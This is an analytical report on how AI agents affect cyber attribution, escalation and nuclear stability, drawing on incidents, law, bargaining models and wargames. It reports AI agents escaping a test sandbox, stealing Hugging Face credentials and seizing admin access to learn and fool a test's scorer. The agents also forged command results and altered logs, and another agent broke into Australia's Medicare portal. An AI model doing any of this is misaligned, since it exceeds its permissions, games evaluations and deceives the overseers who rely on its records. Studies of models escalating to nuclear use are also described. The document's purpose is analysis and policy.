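Attribution means working out who was behind an attack and, if a government chooses, saying so publicly. Investigators start with technical traces, such as the addresses an attack came from and the code it left behind. They compare the attackers' working hours and usual methods with those of known groups, and ask who would want the stolen material. The best evidence often comes from spying on the attackers. In 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had got inside the network of the Russian group now called Midnight Blizzard and watched its members through a security camera.

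AI agents weaken these clues. As the espionage cases showed, code and skill are now weaker evidence of who is responsible. Agents can also work at any hour, and some of their methods come from a model that thousands of unrelated people use. To see how misleading skill can become, suppose states carry out 20 percent of the intrusions into A's ministries, and 80 percent of states' intrusions are highly skilled, compared with 4 percent of everyone else's. A highly skilled intrusion then has an 83 percent chance of being a state's work. If AI raises the share for everyone else to 40 percent, that chance falls to 33 percent, and an investigator still using the old odds would blame governments far too often.

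Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, add that agents can themselves produce false signals, and that one person may control a great many agents. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million accounts. A database error exposed 1.5 million digital keys that identified the agents, so a thief could have acted under someone else's name.

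But attacks that use AI can also leave evidence that older attacks did not. A company that hosts a model can keep the attacker's requests, and many models write out their reasoning before they act, which human hackers rarely do. An attacker who uses a stolen account may still be hard to identify, and one who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no records with a company. The records may also be held in another country. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, the company would hold the records that could prove it was an accident, and Beijing would have little reason to trust them.

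### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents worked in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they escaped through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied them with program packages. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and went looking for them.

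On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and shared them on a message board the agents had improvised inside Artifactory. On 11 July the agents used a malicious dataset to trick Hugging Face's servers into revealing secrets, and later that day they ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one part of a server to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

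*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An investigator with only the victim's logs would have found that very hard to guess.

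The inquiry also found that agents can falsify such records. More than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false command results that agents had planted, though all of these were crude trials and easy to spot. Agents also altered some logs, but not the ones the investigators took the transcripts from.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the ExploitGym test, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone had taken over Artifactory. Staff shut it down, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later.

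When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model had powered it. The company had first tried to analyse the attackers' 17,000 logged actions with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so it used an open-weight model instead. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

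OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI by matching their records. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 19 July after an alarm about its own network. When it contacted Hugging Face the next day, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI (2026) published its admission on 21 July. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that victims of a cyberattack suspect states and hacker groups, and "we don't think about a company like OpenAI".

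The response was mostly legal. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and joined 14 others in telling it to preserve evidence (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). California sued the company in November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

### The Medicare portal, June 2026

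On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to the Hugging Face attack and the risks of capable agents. At the time, the Australian government did not know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public files. The government has found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

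OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email.

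| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim notices | By 16 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| OpenAI's role becomes public | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (97 days) |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese also sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament in October.

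In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This is a weaker commitment than the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggests. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator and "significant penalties". Australia directed these measures at OpenAI and treated the breach as a failure of regulation, not as an act of the United States.

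### RAND's crisis exercise

In spring 2025, before either incident, RAND began a series of exercises on how American leaders might respond to a much worse attack if they didn't know who was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the same scenario, in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

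In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. The players had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

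What the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a runaway AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

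The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of power and military systems and isolating data centres that the attackers might control. Fear of further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive options.

The exercise is better evidence of which questions leaders would ask than of what they would do. Smith and colleagues report themes from notetakers' records, but not how many players favoured each response. Nobody played the Chinese government, which would have been making its own guesses. The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they may have considered a runaway agent sooner than real officials would.

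### From a runaway agent to mistaken retaliation

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* argues that the stakes would be much higher if a government lost control of agents built to attack real targets, and that the result could be a military confrontation. For a runaway agent to cause mistaken retaliation, five things have to happen:

1. An agent breaks into another state's systems without any government having ordered it.
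2. The victim discovers the intrusion but not the reason for it.
3. The victim concludes that a rival government is responsible.
4. It considers the harm serious enough to retaliate.
5. It retaliates before it learns the truth.

The Medicare breach establishes the first premise. Tuquero reports that Anthropic's models have also broken into three organisations' systems without permission. The second premise held for Hugging Face but not for Australia, which did not notice the breach until OpenAI wrote to it.

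Neither incident tested the third premise. Hugging Face publicly accused no one, and both it and OpenAI are American companies. A runaway agent normally isn't trying to frame anybody, so its traces may well lead back to its real owner, as they did to OpenAI's server. The victim is therefore more likely to blame the right country for something it did not intend than to blame the wrong country. With a false flag, the greater danger is that the victim blames the wrong country, because the attacker chooses who will look guilty.

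The fourth premise is weak for the incidents so far, because the agents mainly read and copied data, and states seldom respond to spying with force. But an agent can also do damage that serves no purpose. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents made so many requests that Artifactory stopped working. A similar overload in an air-defence network during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

The fifth premise is doubtful too, because governments have usually been slow to assign blame. The United States took more than seven months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to establish the cause, but they had strong reasons to cooperate, and two hostile governments might never compare their records.

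A crisis would make all of the last three premises more likely. If each had a 10 percent chance of being true in peacetime, given that the ones before it were true, all three would hold after one in 1,000 detected intrusions. If a crisis raised each chance to 50 percent, all three would hold after one in eight. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why two harmless outcomes in peacetime are weak evidence about the risk during a standoff over Taiwan.

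### What the law requires

The main rules on when a state is responsible for an act come from articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, though courts often rely on them. A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, even when officials exceed their orders. If A's armed forces run an AI agent that strays into B's hospital networks, A would probably be responsible, whatever its officers intended. No international court has decided a case about an AI agent.

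A private company's acts usually don't count as the state's. The main exceptions are when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the government later adopts the act as its own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice interpreted control strictly. It found that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the Nicaraguan rebels it had armed and financed, because it had not been shown to control the operations in question. By that standard the Medicare breach was not an act of the United States, since there is no sign that Washington directed OpenAI's research.

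A government may still have duties concerning companies on its territory. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this rule binds them in cyberspace. The duty also depends on what the government knew, and a company that reports nothing leaves its government uninformed.

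An American presidential memorandum of August 2026 makes it harder to separate the acts of companies from those of the state. According to Just Security, it creates a programme in which approved companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. The United States would probably be responsible for those operations, but the law is less clear when a contractor's agent exceeds its instructions. Under the memorandum, officials treat a hacking group as criminal unless intelligence clearly connects it to a foreign government, so an American company's agents could attack hackers whom Beijing regards as its own.

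The law also limits how a victim state may respond. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a state stop its wrongdoing, and the victim may take them only against the state responsible. It must normally demand that the state stop first, and it breaks the law itself if it targets the wrong one. It may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack, and copying files does not count as one. These rules give a government reasons to wait, but it may ignore them if it is frightened.

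### What rapid notification would change

Governments already have some arrangements for warning one another. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other at once about an accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents. Since 2024 the United Nations has run a directory of national contacts for such incidents. None of these arrangements was designed for AI agents. In all of RAND's runs, the players wanted a back channel to China on runaway AI to be set up before a crisis.

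A reporting deadline would solve only part of the problem. If OpenAI had told Australia within three days of 12 August, the warning would have come 57 days after the break-in instead of 83. Most of those 57 days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, and only better monitoring could shorten that period. Sending the warning to an office that works around the clock would also have saved time, since the emailed warning took nine days to reach the officials who coordinate the national response.

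A useful notice would also include details that the victim can check, such as times, addresses and the stolen credentials. Details like these settled the Hugging Face case within a day after the two companies compared records. They prove who carried out the attack, but not that it was an accident, because a government that had ordered it would know them too.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since an admission can lead to subpoenas and lawsuits. And now that real accidents have happened, a spy service that gets caught can blame a runaway AI agent. A should therefore give more weight to a warning that arrives before A has found anything. A spy service that sends such a warning gives up access that might have lasted for months, but it loses nothing by making an excuse after it has been discovered.

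## Whether insecure AI makes a crisis more likely to become a war

States have been hacking one another's computers for decades, and no war is known to have started over it. Insecure AI might change that, or states might spy on and sabotage AI systems without going to war, as they do with other computers. Scholars were debating why hacking so rarely leads to war before any army used a language model, and their explanations suggest what would have to change for attacks on AI to lead to one.

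### Why hacking has seldom led to fighting

In 2012 the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that cyber war had never happened and never would. He defined an act of war as violent, a means to an end and political in purpose, and he knew of no cyberattack that met all three conditions. He classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion. Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that force can be an act of war without killing anyone. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of war. A government that loses its power grid may go to war over it whatever scholars call the attack, so how states have responded to intrusions is more useful evidence.

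Using one of the first large datasets, which they compiled, Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* lists two main findings from decades of research, that escalation is rare and that the death and destruction early forecasters expected did not occur.

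In a 2019 study, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that did the same damage by different means, and found less support for military retaliation when the attackers had used computers. Ordinary citizens don't decide whether to retaliate, but the result suggests that people treat hacking as a separate and less serious kind of act.

Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, argues more broadly that most hacking between states is part of the old competition between spy services, which collect and exploit secrets, undermine the other side's morale and alliances, sabotage its equipment and put sources in place for a future conflict. States expect this from one another. Threats won't stop a rival from collecting information, and governments may tolerate covert campaigns because the alternative is worse. Rovner even thinks a cyber operation could calm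 a crisis by giving a leader who feels pressure to act an option short of force. He makes an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure, which would invite a ferocious response.

The AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026 fit Rovner's view well. Companies closed accounts and governments issued warnings, but no intrusion is known to have led to military retaliation.

But this record comes mostly from peacetime and from unequal opponents. Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warned that nobody had yet seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. India and Pakistan have since fought for four days, in May 2025, with hackers active on both sides, but one short conflict is weak evidence. States may also have held back because hacking did them little harm. A War on the Rocks essay accepts that this limited impact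 helps explain why cyber capabilities have not yet led to conventional war. If AI agents make attacks more damaging, that reason for restraint will weaken.

### How a state can misread an intrusion

*Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine* (Buchanan, 2017) disputed an earlier article in which Rovner portrayed cyber capabilities as something states could use with little blowback. Buchanan's book from the same year applies the security dilemma to hacking. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. A state that fears attack breaks into its rival's networks to learn what the rival is planning. If the rival finds the intruder, it cannot tell whether the intruder came to read files or to prepare an attack, because both begin the same way.

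AI makes spying and sabotage even harder to tell apart. Suppose state B breaks into the servers that run state A's military model, intending only to read what A's officers ask it. If A discovers the break-in during a crisis, it can't quickly rule out that B also secretly altered the model, so it may have to plan as if B had.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows because one side reads an act as more threatening than the other side meant it to be. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It could mistake spying for an attack, malware could spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones, or the state could blame its opponent for something a third party did. A government that believes it is about to lose its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them first.

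These mistakes are more likely when the same equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. A satellite may watch for nuclear launches and also help aim conventional missiles. An enemy who blinds it to win a conventional battle also disables part of the nuclear warning system.

A general-purpose model could further entangle conventional and nuclear operations because it can do many jobs. If one data centre ran both the model that planned supply convoys and the model that summarised nuclear warnings, an enemy trying to disrupt the convoys could also disable the warning summaries. No public evidence shows that a nuclear-armed state has put a language model in its warning or launch system. But the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its most secret networks, and an enemy may not know which jobs they do there.

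Breaking into nuclear command systems is also very hard. Lindsay (2020) writes that the difficulties of gaining remote access and covert control there "cannot be overstated", but warns that an attempt could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. Lindsay and Erik Gartzke have also argued that the secrecy of a successful intrusion can cause trouble. A state can show its rival a tank division without weakening the division, but if it reveals a secret way into the rival's command system, the rival will close it. Such access is therefore more useful for fighting than for making threats, and it may not last long.

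### Why two states might fight over a secret flaw

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so some division of whatever they are disputing should leave both sides better off than fighting. One of his answers was that states have private information about their strength and reasons to hide or exaggerate it.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 10. If A's chance of winning is p, war is worth 100p − 10 to A, and A will refuse any settlement that gives it less. War is worth 100(1 − p) − 10 to B, so B will let A have at most 100p + 10. When both sides agree on p, these limits are 20 apart, and both sides prefer any settlement between those limits to war.

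A relies on an AI model for planning and targeting. It puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it demands at least 60. But B has secretly compromised the model and can make it fail once the fighting starts. B knows that A's real chance is 0.4, so it expects 50 from a war and will offer A at most 50. No settlement satisfies both, so they fight. On average, A gets 30 and B gets 50. If they had divided the territory peacefully, with 40 for A and 60 for B, each would have been 10 better off.

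B can't solve this by telling A that A is weaker than it thinks, because B would say the same even if it had compromised nothing. To be believed, B has to reveal the flaw. If A then repairs its model, A's chance of winning returns to 0.7, it again demands at least 60, and B gets at most 40. B expects 50 from fighting while the flaw is still secret, so it doesn't reveal it.

If A knew about the flaw but could not repair it in time, it would accept anything above 30, and B would still offer up to 50, so they could settle peacefully anywhere in between. A slow repair could therefore make it safer for B to reveal what it had done. Replacing a model can be slow (the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude). But A would be stronger once it had a clean model and might reopen the dispute. Because A can't make a believable promise not to use that future strength, B might prefer to fight while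 it still had the advantage. This is another of Fearon's explanations for war.

| What each side believes about A's chance of winning | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe 0.7 | 60 | 80 | Settlement possible |
| A believes 0.7; B knows it is 0.4 | 60 | 50 | War |
| Both know it is 0.4 | 30 | 50 | Settlement possible |
| A thinks 0.7 and 0.4 equally likely; B knows it is 0.4 | 45 | 50 | Settlement possible |
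| A knows it is 0.7; B wrongly believes 0.4 | 60 | 50 | War |

The fourth row shows how suspicion can keep the peace. If A thinks there is an even chance that B has compromised its model, it puts its chance of winning at 0.55 and settles for 45. A one-in-three chance would be enough for A to settle. But if B has done nothing, A may settle for much less than it could have got. B can also gain by falsely claiming to have compromised the model.

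In the last row, B is the mistaken side. Perhaps A replaced its model in a routine update and unknowingly removed B's backdoor. B still believes it has a winning advantage and refuses to offer more than 50. An attacker's unjustified confidence can therefore cause the same war as a victim's ignorance.

In this model, a secret flaw leads to war only if A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize, which is 0.2 here. If B's tampering had reduced A's chance only to 0.55, the difference would be 0.15, and they could still agree on a settlement that gave A between 60 and 65. If war cost each side 40, the difference would have to be more than 0.8. The costs of nuclear war are so high that a secret flaw is much more likely to start a limited war than a nuclear one, although a limited war can escalate.

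This also means wars are easier to start when they cost less. For OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders, some of whom feared that AI would lower the political cost of war. If sending machines instead of soldiers cut each side's cost to 5, a difference of just over 0.1 would be enough to rule out a settlement.

Real leaders don't calculate like this, and they can't put a number on their chance of winning. They can also make small concessions, call in mediators or wait. The example shows which beliefs would be dangerous, but not how often leaders hold them or how they would act on them.

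### What people did in wargames

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested similar beliefs in a game played by 580 people in 115 teams. The game was about nuclear command, meaning the sensors, communications and people through which leaders receive warnings and send orders to nuclear forces. It included a secret flaw in a system that a state depends on, but not a compromised AI model.

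Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly chose which teams had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its weapons, and which teams were told that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Some teams were in both groups and some were in neither.

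| | Had an exploit | Had an exploit and a vulnerability | Had a vulnerability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the exploit they had been given in the second crisis | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 percent did in the second. If the four groups were about equal in size, those were roughly six teams that had only an exploit and three that had both. These numbers are small, but they count against the fear that a vulnerable state will rush to fire first. Many players with only a vulnerability said it had made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, often because they doubted that the weapons would work. Suspicion produced the same caution in the bargaining example.

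Having an exploit made teams bolder. Schneider and colleagues described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, including the same doubts about how long the effect would last, yet players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's. In the second crisis, just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. All but four of the 43 teams that planned to attack or disable the enemy's nuclear forces intended to use a cyberattack on nuclear command. Many players thought that because such a cyberattack was covert, it was less likely than other options to escalate the crisis.

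Some vulnerable teams reacted more dangerously. To make sure they could still retaliate, they let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or handed the launch to an automatic system. One team ordered its commanders to answer even a successful cyberattack on nuclear command with nuclear weapons. These measures would make a state harder to disarm, but they would also make an accident or a misread intrusion much more likely to start a nuclear war. An automatic system that used AI could also be open to the kind of tampering it was supposed to protect against.

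The game's results weaken Acton's warning but do not refute it. The game had no live opponent, so players never had to deal with an enemy's reply. The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. Most players were American, and only 16 percent said they were experts on nuclear matters. In a real crisis, a government that saw its missile silos under attack might feel much more pressure to fire than a team that had only read about a software flaw.

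CSIS ran a different test in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, changing what players knew about how far a rival had adopted AI had no observable effect on their strategy. The two sets of games suggest that leaders won't panic merely because a rival has AI or because their own systems might have a flaw. The greater danger seems to be a government that is sure it has found a flaw in its rival's systems.

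Schneider drew a similar conclusion in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), an interview with Texas National Security Review. She had expected the uncertainty of cyber operations to cause escalation, but in her games it confused people and slowed them down, while having a cyber capability made them more confident. She considers deliberate nuclear use, in which a leader decides that it serves a purpose, more likely than inadvertent or accidental use. Her article *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that highly centralised networks encourage deliberate escalation. An attacker is more tempted to strike when disabling a few points would disable the whole network, which could happen if every command relied on a single AI model.

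### What language models do in simulated crises

Central Command reportedly used Claude to simulate battle scenarios during the Iran war, so a model's recommendations matter even if no one has tampered with it. Researchers have tested what models would recommend by having them play the role of leaders.

In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in a few runs they ended up using nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional conflict between the United States and China. Both teams used models that are now several generations old.

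In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three later models. All three sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 about 0.9 times. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on, which would not show up if each question were asked only once.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known recent study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game software replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent saw the result without knowing it was an accident.

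In 95 percent of the games, at least one side passed the point on Payne's scale that marks the use of tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons. This figure overstates how often the models used such weapons, because it includes threats of a larger strike, which rank higher on the scale. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen.

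None of the models picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and the models sometimes exploited their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. A military AI agent that had malfunctioned, or that an enemy had tampered with, could create the same confusion about intent in a real crisis.

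GPT-5.2 passed the tactical nuclear mark in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. But a government that tested the model only in crises without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

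Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to using such games to predict human behaviour, because wargames are meant to show how people think under pressure and games between models show only how models behave. They also suggest why models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts rarely reach a model's training data.

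Their objection doesn't make the games irrelevant to governments that take advice from models, but Payne's models were playing to win, not answering questions as an adviser does. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to advice. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis and conflict scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

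Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. How often they recommended either threatening or using them ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Z.AI's GLM. On average, models did so about 10 percent of the time when advising the United States and 31 percent when advising North Korea. Some of this difference may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

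The contrast with Payne's results suggests that the design of a test affects the result at least as much as the model does. A model playing a side that will lose unless it acts has a reason to escalate that a model answering a single question as an adviser lacks. Neither test shows what happens when a worried official argues with a model for an hour and then briefs a president.

The models were also inconsistent. In the escalation scenarios, a model's five answers to the same question all matched only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This inconsistency would make tampering harder to notice, because an official who received an unusually aggressive recommendation could attribute it to the model's normal variation.

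Small changes to the question also affected the models' recommendations. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

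Nobody in these studies was trying to manipulate the models. An enemy that could plant text in the reports a model reads could search more freely for wording that had the effect it wanted. It might want A's model to sound more alarmed, so that A would waste its forces or look like the aggressor. It might also want the model to sound calmer, so that A would react too late.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more warlike than officials would be. It is also entirely in English, and its fixed list of options leaves out steps such as private talks. When the models could reject all the listed options in a sample of the escalation questions, they did so 19 percent of the time. Newer models may answer differently.

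### Less time to decide

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and leaders would have only part of that time to decide what to do. AI could give them more time to decide. If it cut the time needed for an assessment from ten minutes to two, leaders would have eight more minutes to question it. Schneider points out that software can also combine data from many kinds of sensors, so a state no longer has to rely on a few satellites to detect a launch.

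Military planners value speed because it lets them act before the enemy does, and if both sides think like this, waiting becomes dangerous for both. The leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* similarly warns that in nuclear command, faster detection could help a state respond but leave less time to deliberate in a crisis. It adds that AI would bring new weaknesses for adversaries to manipulate.

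A few minutes can be enough for someone to stop a false alarm from escalating, as happened during the Cuban missile crisis. Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* describes how, in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong signal, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them. AI might have recognised the bear, but a system designed to launch the aircraft faster could have left the officer too little time to intervene.

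An attacker could also exploit how quickly its victim has to decide. If B knows that A's leaders will have only five minutes to consider a warning, a false report needs to hold up under only five minutes of checking. A government that suspects its AI may be compromised can build in a delay and require confirmation from a source the AI doesn't control. It might then react too late to a real attack, a risk it is more likely to accept if its nuclear forces can survive a first strike.

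### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made such a commitment in some form.

The American and Chinese statement is a political commitment with no means of verification. It rules out the most extreme arrangement, in which a machine decides to launch, and so discourages the automatic systems that some of the wargame teams chose. But it applies only to the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning written by a compromised model would still have complied with it.

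The statement also doesn't forbid either country to hack the other's nuclear command. The two governments could add that promise, but neither could verify that the other was keeping it, since such intrusions are meant to stay hidden. The wargames also suggest that the promise would be hard to keep in a serious crisis. Schneider and colleagues recommend that states spread their command systems over more sites and connections, so that no rival can be confident of disabling them. This requires neither an agreement nor the trust of rivals.

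## Arms racing and attacks on a rival's AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI can hurry to build better AI of its own or try to stop the rival from building any. Either response can leave both sides less safe, even if neither wants a war.

### When competition becomes an arms race

Robert Jervis gave the standard account of the security dilemma in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Fortifications, for example, make a state safer without threatening anyone. But if attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, even states that want only safety will arm against each other.

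Rivals can rarely tell defensive AI from offensive AI. A model that finds flaws in a state's own networks, so that the state can repair them, can also find similar flaws in a rival's. Whether AI makes attacking easier is less clear. In hacking, much depends on how fast each side repairs its systems. On land, James Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross ground and expose themselves to better-aimed fire. His paper is in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

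In an arms race, two or more states build up their weapons unusually fast, each because the other is doing it. Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit this description, because the Pentagon was spending less than 1 percent of its budget on AI and the technology was more like electricity than a missile. He still saw a security dilemma, in which armed forces afraid of falling behind might use systems they had not properly tested.

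The case for calling it a race has grown stronger since then, at least in Washington. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They also quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

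But an arms race needs two sides, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Michael Mazarr of RAND similarly writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* urges the United States to see the competition the same way, as a marathon rather than a sprint.

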